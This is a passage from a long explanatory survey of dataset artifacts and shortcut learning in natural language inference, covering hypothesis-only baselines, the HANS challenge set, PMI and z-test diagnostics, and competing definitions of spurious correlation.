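# Subtle and unknown dataset biases in larger pretrained language models

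## Known cues in inference datasets and the question about larger models

In research on language models, a dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the right answer but has little to do with the question. Suppose that people who write false statements for a dataset use the word "not" more often than people who write true ones. A model can then score well by answering "false" whenever "not" appears, but it will fail on text by people with other habits. Researchers call the regularity a dataset artifact if it comes from the way people made the data, and they call the model's rule a shortcut. The broader term, spurious correlation, has several competing definitions, the simplest of which is a link between a feature and a label that does not hold outside the dataset.

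In 2018 and 2019, researchers documented two such cues in detail: negation words and word overlap. Larger models have since done better on tests built around these cues. It is much harder to find out whether those models have stopped using accidental correlations or now use subtler ones that nobody tests for.

### The task and the people who wrote its data

Most of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock," leaves open whether "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family," and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language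 Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this example because each hypothesis reflects a habit of the people who wrote them: a vague number for entailment, an invented purpose for neutral and a "not" for contradiction. Someone who had seen enough such examples could guess all three labels without reading the premise.

The example comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, helped produce its 570,152 pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included a sample about two dogs running through a field, with "There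 are animals outdoors" as the true caption and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one. In the dataset, Gururangan and colleagues found "outdoors" and "animal" among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses typical of neutral pairs. They suspected that the sample had primed the workers.

Bowman and colleagues checked the labels on about 57,000 pairs by having four more people judge each one. In 98% of cases, at least three of the five labels agreed. The check tested whether each label fit its pair, but a hypothesis can reveal the label on its own, so the dataset can be biased even if every example is labeled correctly.

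Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI). The dataset involved 387 annotators and has 433,000 pairs across ten genres, from telephone calls to travel guides. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Mismatched pairs differ from the training data in topic and style, but workers wrote them in response to the same kind of prompt, so they are poor at revealing the workers' habits.

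### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use models trained with the method that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced in *BERT*. The model is first pretrained, without human labels, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It learns to predict a selected 15% of the tokens from the words on either side, and to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Fine-tuning then adds a single output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled examples such as MNLI pairs. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and scored 84.6% on the matched MNLI test, while the large version has 340 million and scored 86.7%. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps the BERT design, but trains for longer on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16 and drops the passage-order task.

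Models learn the artifacts during fine-tuning, which strengthens whatever predicts the label in the labelled data. Relying on a word that correlates with the label reduces the loss just as understanding the sentence does.

### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on matched genres and 52.3% on mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for guessing. The similar matched and mismatched scores suggest that the workers' habits carried over across genres.

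In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on six. SNLI was the worst case, with 69.0% accuracy. In SNLI, they counted "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "Sleeping" 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict them is to say the person is asleep. Length is also a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral.

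Negation became the standard example of a cue, partly because exceptions to it are so rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used an MNLI training split of 206,175 pairs, only 1,521 of which were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model trained on it sees very few examples where the shortcut is wrong.

A hypothesis-only model can sometimes draw on knowledge of the world, which is hardly a flaw in the dataset. In one of the ten datasets, the model of Poliak and colleagues correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". In another, it seems to have learned the spurious cue that ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not entailed.

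Early evidence is mixed on whether models trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs rely on cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether fastText had labeled each example correctly from the hypothesis alone. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the examples fastText got right and 72.7% on the rest. They interpreted the gap as a sign of heavy reliance on artifacts, though some of it may arise because pairs without giveaway words are also subtler. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that when premises were removed from the MNLI development set, BERT scored 35.5% and RoBERTa 35.2%, no better than guessing, while an older recurrent network scored 45.2%. This is only weak evidence that the pretrained models don't rely on the cues. A model trained on pairs may give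 every example the same label when the premise is missing, which would produce the same score, and it could still rely on giveaway words such as "nobody" when the premise is present.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went after a cue that the hypothesis alone cannot reveal. Workers often produced an entailed sentence by trimming or rearranging the premise, so a model might learn that shared words mean entailment. McCoy and colleagues spelled this out as three rules, each a special case of the one before:

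- *Lexical overlap:* a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- *Subsequence:* a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- *Constituent:* a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

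They then generated 30,000 pairs from thirty sentence templates and called the set HANS. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and tested it on HANS. Guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns.

| Rule | MNLI training pairs that support it | MNLI training pairs that contradict it | BERT on HANS, rule right | BERT on HANS, rule wrong |
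|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT's failure on HANS came mostly from learning what scores well on MNLI, rather than from the difficulty of HANS or an inability to do the task. Mechanical Turk workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was similar whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%). When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI.

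In the study, 133 of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can account for them by learning a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the first. When the added training data included passive premises only with the answer "not entailed", BERT got 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses. Most likely, the data added to correct one shortcut had taught BERT another, which was to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

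HANS also made it standard to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution testing. In-distribution testing draws the test examples from the same source as the training examples. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) writes this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. In out-of-distribution testing, the two distributions differ. Only this second kind of test can penalise a shortcut, because in the first kind the artifact is as reliable at test time as it was in training. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT's in-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three passes through MNLI, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth, so stopping at the plateau would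 have produced a model that did worse on HANS.

### What the standard diagnostics can detect

To use a **hypothesis-only classifier**, researchers only have to decide which half of the input to hide. They don't have to guess the cue in advance, and any cue the classifier can learn will raise its score. However, the score does not identify the cue, and the classifier cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences, such as overlap. The score also depends on the classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) got 61.6% on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, which is less than fastText scored seven years earlier.

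Researchers still use this method to vet new data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, withheld the premises from two 27-billion-parameter models. Their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 76–88 to 21–29, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. Such a result can rule out cues in the hypotheses only if the model was first trained on the dataset's hypotheses, because otherwise it has little way to learn which words go with which label.

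**Ranking words by pointwise mutual information** (PMI) does identify giveaways. The measure compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

With three equally common labels, a word found only in contradictions gets a PMI of log 3, about 1.1. A word with 40% of its occurrences in contradictions gets about 0.18. A word seen only once also gets 1.1, so analysts have to choose a cutoff. Poliak and colleagues ignored words with fewer than five occurrences, and Gururangan and colleagues smoothed their counts by adding 100. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) object that such cutoffs are arbitrary and that the ranking misses very frequent words that lean slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to" towards neutral, which a significance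 test detects. PMI also scores one word at a time, and even the top-ranked words are not very frequent. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the artifacts in these datasets are diverse, so the well-known cues account for only part of the label leakage.

Challenge sets such as HANS test the trained model directly, and a model that follows the targeted rule cannot pass. But someone has to think of the rule first, and passing doesn't show that the model avoids other rules. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that finding the biases in an established dataset is slow and expensive, and may require private details of how the annotators worked.

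These tools are now routine well beyond NLI. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites them as established background for fact verification, where models that see only the claim can perform comparably to models that also see the evidence.

### The substitution claim and its rivals

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) warn that "increasingly-powerful models keep exploiting ever-smaller spurious correlations". They describe an arms race in which dataset builders remove the examples a model solves easily, larger models solve what is left, and the builders filter harder. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test built this way, rose from 47% for the first baselines to 93%.

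Theirs is an opinion paper, and the climb in scores does not settle the matter. Scores would climb in the same way if larger models were simply better at the task. To be testable, the substitution claim has to come apart into three statements:

1. Reliance on obvious cues, such as negation and overlap, falls as models grow.
2. Reliance on weaker cues stays level or rises.
3. The usual diagnostics miss the weaker cues.

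The claim about obvious cues is easy to check because tests for it already exist. The other two claims are hard to establish together. To measure how much a model relies on a weak cue, an experimenter has to identify the cue, and anyone can then build a challenge set for it. The claim about diagnostics therefore has to concern the tests that people actually run, rather than every test they could run.

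A rival account is that large models abandon shortcuts altogether. Du and colleagues come close to this view in their survey, which mainly covers models under a billion parameters. They write that smaller models are more prone to capture spurious patterns and that larger versions show a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. But the substitution claim also predicts a smaller gap on tests like HANS. The two accounts make different predictions only about weaker cues, which a challenge set for overlap does not measure.

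The other rival explanation is that models still rely on the old cues. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI still use word overlap, which shifts the predicted probability by 11 to 15 percentage points. These model families date from 2018 and 2019, so the result cannot show what happens at much larger sizes. The same explanation may not hold for every cue. Tu and colleagues found that larger models improved clearly on HANS but barely on PAWS, a paraphrase test in which two sentences share nearly all their words but differ in meaning.

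## Why biased writing makes almost any word predict a label

Researchers found the negation and overlap cues early because these cues are extreme. A theory from Gardner and colleagues gives reason to expect a great many weaker ones. If the people who write a dataset have even a slight habit of pairing a word with one label, the word becomes correlated with that label, and collecting more sentences from the same people doesn't remove the correlation. The theory doesn't establish whether larger models use these weak correlations.

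### Tasks in which no single word gives the answer

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, carries information about the label. In their simplest version, an input is a list of yes-or-no features x_1, x_2 and so on, each recording something like whether a given word is present, and the label y is 0 or 1. The task is a competency problem if

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature i

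where p(y | x_i) is the probability that the label is 1 when feature i is present. With three equally common labels, as in SNLI, the figure is one third.

The whole input can still determine the label. Suppose two words each appear in half of all inputs, independently, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Knowing whether one of the words is present leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but knowing about both determines the label. Gardner and colleagues think that understanding language is like this, with the information in how words combine.

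Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise in real reviews, so treating it as a positive sign helps a program sort them accurately. But a competent speaker knows that "amazing" also appears in negated sentences, sarcasm and metaphor, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore consider the correlation useful for sorting reviews but a distraction when testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and they say data for such a test should not contain it.

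Real text does not meet the standard their definition sets. They concede that the choice of what counts as a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they use single words for most of their analysis. The derivation that follows uses 0.5 only as a point of comparison, so it does not depend on calling every departure from the standard spurious, which critics object to.

### How a habit turns into a correlation

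To model biased writing, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who works by rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates and throwing some of them away:

1. The writer thinks of an example from an unbiased source, in which the competency condition holds.
2. If the example contains word i and has the label 0, the writer discards it with probability r_i and starts again.
3. Any other example goes into the dataset.

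Suppose a writer thinks of 1,000 reviews containing "amazing", half of them positive and half negative, and discards a tenth of the negative ones because they feel odd. That leaves 500 positive and 450 negative reviews, so 52.6% of the reviews with "amazing" are now positive. In general, if f_i is the share of unbiased examples that contain the word, the writer keeps positive examples with the word at a rate of f_i / 2 and negative ones at a rate of f_i (1 − r_i) / 2. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then

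p_b(y | x_i) = (f_i / 2) / (f_i / 2 + f_i (1 − r_i) / 2) = 1 / (2 − r_i)

where the subscript b stands for "biased". Gardner and colleagues reach the same result by a slightly longer route. Because each discard sends the writer back to the start, the probability of ending up with a positive example that contains the word satisfies

p_b(y, x_i) = f_i / 2 + (f_i r_i / 2) × p_b(y, x_i)

which gives p_b(y, x_i) = f_i / (2 − f_i r_i). The same reasoning gives (2f_i − f_i r_i) / (2 − f_i r_i) for the probability of any example with the word, and dividing the first by the second gives 1 / (2 − r_i) again. With no bias the result is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r_i rises to 1. The frequency f_i cancels out, so a given habit tilts a rare word exactly as far as a common one.

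Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of what biased writing produces, and do not believe that people write this way. The model is also one-sided, because its writer rejects only one combination of word and label. If the writer also rejected other combinations, some biases would cancel out. The biases of different writers would also cancel out if their habits were unrelated.

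The model treats each word separately, but in real sentences a bias can spread from a word to its neighbours. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that every occurrence of "nobody is" has the contradiction label, so each one also adds to the count of "is" in contradictions. If a tenth of an otherwise unbiased word's occurrences are next to "nobody", about 40% of its occurrences will be in contradictions instead of a third. This helps explain how nearly every word in a dataset could become associated with a label, even if the writers' habits involve only a few hundred words.

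### Testing whether a word leans

In a finite dataset, a word can lean towards a label by luck. To tell luck from bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences has the label in question, then

z = (p̂ − p_0) / √( p_0 (1 − p_0) / n )

where p_0 is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so a z of 3 means that the word leans three times as far as chance usually takes it.

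SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so testing each at the usual 1% significance level would produce about 280 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by 28,000 to hold the chance of even one false alarm to about 1%. The resulting significance level of 0.00000036 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.96.

Take the writer who discards one example in ten, with two labels. The share settles at 1 / 1.9, or 0.526, which is 0.026 above 0.5. Setting z to 4.96 and solving for n gives

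n = (4.96 × (2 − r) / r)² = (4.96 × 19)² ≈ 8,900

so the word has to occur about 8,900 times before its expected lean reaches the threshold. Even then luck decides which side of the line it falls on, and it would take about 14,000 occurrences to detect the bias nine times out of ten. A writer who discards half of the unwanted examples gives the game away after about 220 occurrences. One who discards one in a hundred would leave a lean of a quarter of a percentage point, which would take nearly a million occurrences to detect.

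### Do larger datasets deviate more?

The abstract of *Competency Problems* states that realistic datasets "will increasingly deviate from competency problems as dataset size increases". The derivation supports only some readings of this claim. The table shows what happens for the writer with r = 0.1 as the word becomes more common.

| Occurrences of the word | Typical chance deviation (points) | Deviation due to bias (points) | Expected z |
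|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 2.6 | 16.6 |

As n grows, chance deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the deviation due to bias stays the same because 1 / (2 − r) does not depend on n. As a result, z grows, and so does the probability that a test will detect the bias. A larger dataset by the same writers does not deviate further from the competency standard. If anything, its observed shares are slightly closer to the standard on average, because chance contributes less to the deviation.

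In the body of the paper, Gardner and colleagues write more precisely that more data leaves the expected value unchanged. Their broader statement is true under their definition of an artifact, which requires the observed share to differ from 0.5 by a statistically significant amount. Under that definition, a word can become an artifact simply because someone collects more sentences, even though the writers' habits stay the same. As evidence, they compare all of SNLI with a random 24% of it and find many fewer artifacts in the smaller sample. But cutting the data to 24% roughly halves every z, so a word with a z of 9 in the full dataset would fall to about 4.4, below the significance threshold, even though its bias is unchanged.

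They also print a formula for the variance of p̂ that has one square too many:

((1 − r_i) / (2 − r_i)²)² / n

For a share of p = 1 / (2 − r_i), the binomial variance is p(1 − p) / n, or (1 − r_i) / (2 − r_i)² / n. With no bias, the printed formula gives 1/(16n) instead of the correct 1/(4n), so it understates the standard deviation by half. Gardner and colleagues repeat the formula in the published EMNLP version. The error doesn't affect their results, because the z-test uses the correct denominator and both formulas shrink in proportion to 1/n.

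Linguists had long recognized that detecting a bias is different from measuring its size. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that people never choose words at random, so a test for randomness will always reject it given enough text. He compared this to shopping, where a thousand supermarket trips will show that people buy strawberries and cream together. With a billion trips, a test would very likely also find a link between cat food and shoe polish, because both purchases might depend faintly on the weather or the day of the week, but that result would mainly reflect the amount of data.

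Kilgarriff also tried this on real text. He randomly assigned 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech, to two halves, so any difference between the halves was arbitrary. He then computed a measure of difference for each word that would average 0.5 if individual words had fallen into the halves at random. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group. The averages were higher than 0.5 because a text that uses a word once tends to use it again, so the word's occurrences are not independent.

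SNLI's examples are also clumped by writer. Its roughly 2,500 workers wrote more than 200 pairs each on average, and a worker who likes a certain phrase will use it many times. The z-test treats these repeats as independent evidence, so it underestimates the variance due to chance, especially for frequent words. This makes words just above the threshold less trustworthy, but it can hardly explain the words with the highest z-scores. The phrase "for a" in SNLI hypotheses has a z of 63.6 for the neutral label, and clumping would have to multiply the chance variance by about 160 to bring that down to the threshold.

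Koplenig (2019) went further and argued that corpus linguists should give up significance tests, because collected text does not meet the assumptions needed to generalize from a sample to a language. This objection is weaker here because Gardner and colleagues are studying the dataset itself, which is what a model trains on, and they expect the null hypothesis to fail. But it still gives a reason not to measure a dataset's bias by the number of words above the line, at least without comparing datasets of equal size.

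### Frequent words in SNLI

For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set p_0 to one third and computed a z for every word and label. They found a "very large number" of words above the line. Some were familiar from earlier studies, such as "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" for contradiction, "outdoors", "person" and "animal" for entailment, and "vacation" and "competition" for neutral. Others have no obvious connection to their label. The words "for" and "to" had the two highest values for neutral, while "there" ranked first and "near" fifth for entailment.

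Purpose clauses plausibly explain some of these, since they are typical of neutral hypotheses and many need a "for" or a "to". Still, few people looking for shortcuts would think to build a challenge set around the word "to".

Ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) passes over them because, when the labels are equally common, the ranking depends only on the share p̂(y | x_i) and ignores how often the word occurs. Two invented words show the difference:

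| | Always in contradictions, 300 occurrences | 38% in neutral pairs, 60,000 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| z | 24.5 | 24.2 |
| Extra correct answers from following the cue | 200 | 2,800 |

PMI ranks the first word far higher, while z ranks the two equally. The last row counts how many more examples a model would get right by following the cue than by guessing among the three labels. The weak cue yields fourteen times as many extra correct answers in total because the word is so common. A model gains these answers only where it has no better evidence, and one that understood both sentences would need neither cue. But early in training, or on pairs that are hard for the model, learning a common word's slight association with a label could still improve accuracy.

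The more often a word occurs, the smaller the lean it needs to be significant. With three labels, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time. At 10,000 occurrences the threshold is 36%, and at 100,000 it is 34.1%, less than one percentage point above one third. Because the test detects very small leans in the most common words, researchers should report the size of the lean along with z.

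Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) published some of the actual values for SNLI in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Among single words in the hypothesis, "outside" has a value of 102.2 for entailment, while "sleeping" has 92.9 and "nobody" 68.4 for contradiction. This order differs from the earlier one, in which "there" led for entailment. The difference may arise because they counted words in the premise and the hypothesis separately, which suggests that the exact ranking depends on how words are counted.

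Wu and colleagues also tested features other than words. They trained a BERT-base model on the hypotheses alone and treated its prediction as a feature. Its z was between 422 and 436 for each of the three labels, several times that of any single word. The z is higher partly because every example has a prediction, while a given word appears in only some examples. The rest of the difference is presumably due to the model combining many weak clues. For example, if nine words each indicated the correct one of two labels 52.6% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would be right about 56% of the time. Words in real sentences are not independent, so the gain could be smaller or larger. Either way, a list of single words understates how well a hypothesis predicts its label.

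The z-test cannot distinguish a writer's habit from a rule of grammar. Gardner and colleagues also applied it to a parsing problem, in which a program decides whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("We ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("We ate spaghetti with meatballs"). In a collection of English web text, they found many pairs of a verb and a preposition that were associated with one answer. One of the strongest was "have" with "of", which they exempt in a footnote because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases. By the strict competency standard, it should still count as an artifact. They also used a z threshold of 1.96 for this analysis, far below the corrected threshold they used for SNLI, so more of the pairs above it may be there by chance.

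### Do models pick up these leans?

A correlation in the data matters only if a model learns it. Gardner and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned, ALBERT-base (a compact relative of BERT) on SNLI and RoBERTa-base on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset. They gave each model a single word, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the probability of a label over the two inputs.

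They did this for words that occur at least 20 times in the dataset, and assigned each word to the label for which its z was highest. For each label they then compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. If the model had learned nothing from the correlations, the two groups should get about the same probability.

| Dataset and model | Label | Gap between high-z and low-z words (points) |
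|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ALBERT-base | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI, ALBERT-base | Neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI, ALBERT-base | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE, RoBERTa-base | Entailment | 2.2 |

The gaps on SNLI are large enough to suggest that the model had learned some of the words' associations with labels. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural. They chose them because swapping words inside real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. A model may treat "near" differently on its own than in a sentence, where the other words provide better evidence.

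The experiment also does not show that subtle cues matter by themselves, because the 50 words with the highest z include well-known cues. In the values from Wu and colleagues, "sleeping", "nobody" and "no" are the top three single words for contradiction. A model that responded strongly to a few of these words could produce much of the 12.5-point gap, even if it ignored words that lean only slightly. To test the weak cues separately, the experiment would have had to leave out words with a high PMI and measure the gap again. The neutral label comes closest to such a test, since "for" and "to" top its list, and its gap is the smallest of the three on SNLI.

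Gardner and colleagues attribute the small gap on RTE to the dataset's size, which is about a hundredth of SNLI's. This is plausible because a model in training, like the z-test, cannot reliably detect a weak association between a word and a label from a few dozen occurrences, but might from tens of thousands. More data would then make a model rely more on weak cues, even if the data were no more biased. But the RTE result also comes from a different model, and in a small dataset, more of the association between the highest-z words and their labels is due to chance. Fine-tuning one model on SNLI samples of increasing size would be a fairer check.

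Both models were small even by 2021 standards, and the experiment included no larger version of either, so it doesn't show what happens to weak cues as models grow.

### Later uses of the test

Dataset builders have since adopted the z-test, with adjustments, as a routine check. *CKBP v2* (2023), a set of commonsense statements that experts judged plausible or implausible, sets p_0 to each label's actual share because implausible statements are more common. With p_0 at one half, nearly every common word would have seemed to be associated with "implausible". Of 3,852 words, 83 exceeded the test's threshold, which the paper describes as relatively few. However, the vocabulary is about a seventh the size of SNLI's, and in a small dataset most words are too rare for the test to detect any but strong associations. If the two labels had been equally common, a word would have needed 21 occurrences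 to exceed the threshold, even if it had the same label every time.

Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran the test while building *JAMP*, a dataset of Japanese inference problems about time. They generated sentences from templates, so they could change the vocabulary or the templates whenever a word was too strongly associated with a label. In the final dataset, nearly every word was below the test's threshold, except a common past-tense form that was close to it. In Temporal NLI, an earlier dataset on the same subject, a substantial number of words were above the threshold. The method used for *JAMP* covers only single words, but a template can also create a cue through sentence structure, as happened when BERT learned from the added HANS-like data to answer "not entailed" to passive premises.

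The test has also found words that predict a label in machine-generated text. *WANLI* (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate new inference pairs modelled on difficult MNLI examples, which crowdworkers then labelled and occasionally revised. The paper balanced the labels and reduced the size of MNLI before comparing the two datasets. In a separate check at equal size, a fastText classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI, so the hypotheses alone revealed less about the label in WANLI. But the test still found words in WANLI that were associated with a label. Apart from "not" and "no", they were mostly different from the words found in MNLI, and it was harder to see why words such as "second" and "was" would predict anything.

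WANLI's premises also help predict the label, and a classifier given only the premises scored 42.9%. MNLI's premises cannot do this because, by design, each one appears with all three labels. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every pair.

When language models write the hypotheses, single words can strongly predict a label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) looked for words with at least 80% of their occurrences under one label. In the generated data, one such word was "There" at the start of entailed hypotheses. In SNLI, "there" has the highest z for entailment but doesn't meet the 80% threshold, so the language models had in effect turned a slight human habit into a strong one. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses of one generated dataset also did much better on other generated datasets than on SNLI. The generated datasets therefore seem to share biases, which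 pooling them would not average out.

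## Telling harmful correlations from legitimate ones

Gardner and colleagues' standard faults "cat" in SNLI and "amazing" in film reviews equally, because each word predicts a label on its own. Most people would treat them differently, since "amazing" usually expresses praise, while cats have nothing in particular to do with contradiction. If almost every word in a dataset predicts some label, researchers need a way to decide which correlations a model should ignore, and they have not agreed on one.

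### Three definitions tried on four words

Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three meanings of "spurious" in language research:

- *No apparent reason:* the feature and the label go together, but nothing about the world explains why.
- *Does not generalize:* the correlation works for some examples and fails in new contexts.
- *Every word:* any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which is the competency standard.

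The table applies them to "cat" and "not", which predict contradiction in SNLI, and to "pizza" and "amazing", which both predict praise in a hypothetical set of restaurant reviews.

| Word | No apparent reason | Does not generalize | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Spurious | Spurious outside SNLI and similar data | Spurious |
| "not" | Disputed | Depends on how other writers use negation | Spurious |
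| "pizza" | Disputed | Spurious where reviewers dislike pizza | Spurious |
| "amazing" | Genuine | Mostly holds, but fails with negation and sarcasm | Spurious |

Whether the correlation between "not" and contradiction is harmful is disputed, because anyone who wants to contradict a sentence has good reason to negate it. A correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews also has a reason if the reviewers like pizza, but that reason concerns their tastes rather than the meaning of the sentence. Testing whether a correlation generalizes avoids this dispute, but someone has to choose the new texts on which it must hold, and that choice can also be disputed because no correlation holds in every conceivable set of texts.

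In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers to see how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. They found that 44% appealed to generalization, 36% to relevance for the task, 28% to harm and 18% to whether a human would use the cue, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 papers used the definition from statistics, an association without a causal link. Formal definitions can be just as imprecise. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, but the attribute must predict the label in the training data to be useful as a shortcut.

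### A toy language with known causes

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compared the every-word definition with the causal one by inventing a tiny language in which the causes are known. Each sentence has three parts: a food (X₁, such as "the pizza"), a linking verb (X₂, such as "is" or "isn't") and an adjective phrase (X₃, such as "delicious"). It also has two labels, the food under review (Z) and the sentiment (Y). The causal model is

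U := N_U
(X₁, X₂, X₃) := f_X(U, N_X)
Z := f_Z(X₁, N_Z)
Y := f_Y(X₂, X₃, N_Y)

where ":=" means that the right side produces the left. U is a hidden background cause, each N is independent random noise, and each f is a fixed function. Since Y depends only on the verb and the adjective, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" cannot change the sentiment.

The name for this property is counterfactual invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined it for models. A model f is invariant to an attribute if

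f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

where X(a) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had had the value a, with all else unchanged. Eisenstein asks the same of the true label: would it stay the same if only this part of the sentence were different?

**A label can be invariant to a word and still correlate with it.** The function f_X is a grammar whose rules each have a probability, and its opening rule picks the food and the sentiment together:

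| Food and sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α) / 4 | 0.40 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α) / 4 | 0.40 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α) / 4 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α) / 4 | 0.10 |

The parameter α runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the food and the sentiment are unrelated. Suppose α is 0.6 and the grammar always names the food it has picked. Then 80% of pizza reviews are positive (0.40 / 0.50), and 20% of sushi reviews are. A model that predicted sentiment from the food alone would be right 80% of the time. If it were tested on reviews from a town where α was −0.6, it would be right 20% of the time, even though the words still meant the same things.

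**A label can depend on a word and not correlate with it.** Two more parameters, β₊ and β₋, set how often positive and negative reviews avoid negation:

| Sentiment | Form of the sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "is delicious" | β₊ |
| Positive | "isn't disappointing" | 1 − β₊ |
| Negative | "is disappointing" | β₋ |
| Negative | "isn't delicious" | 1 − β₋ |

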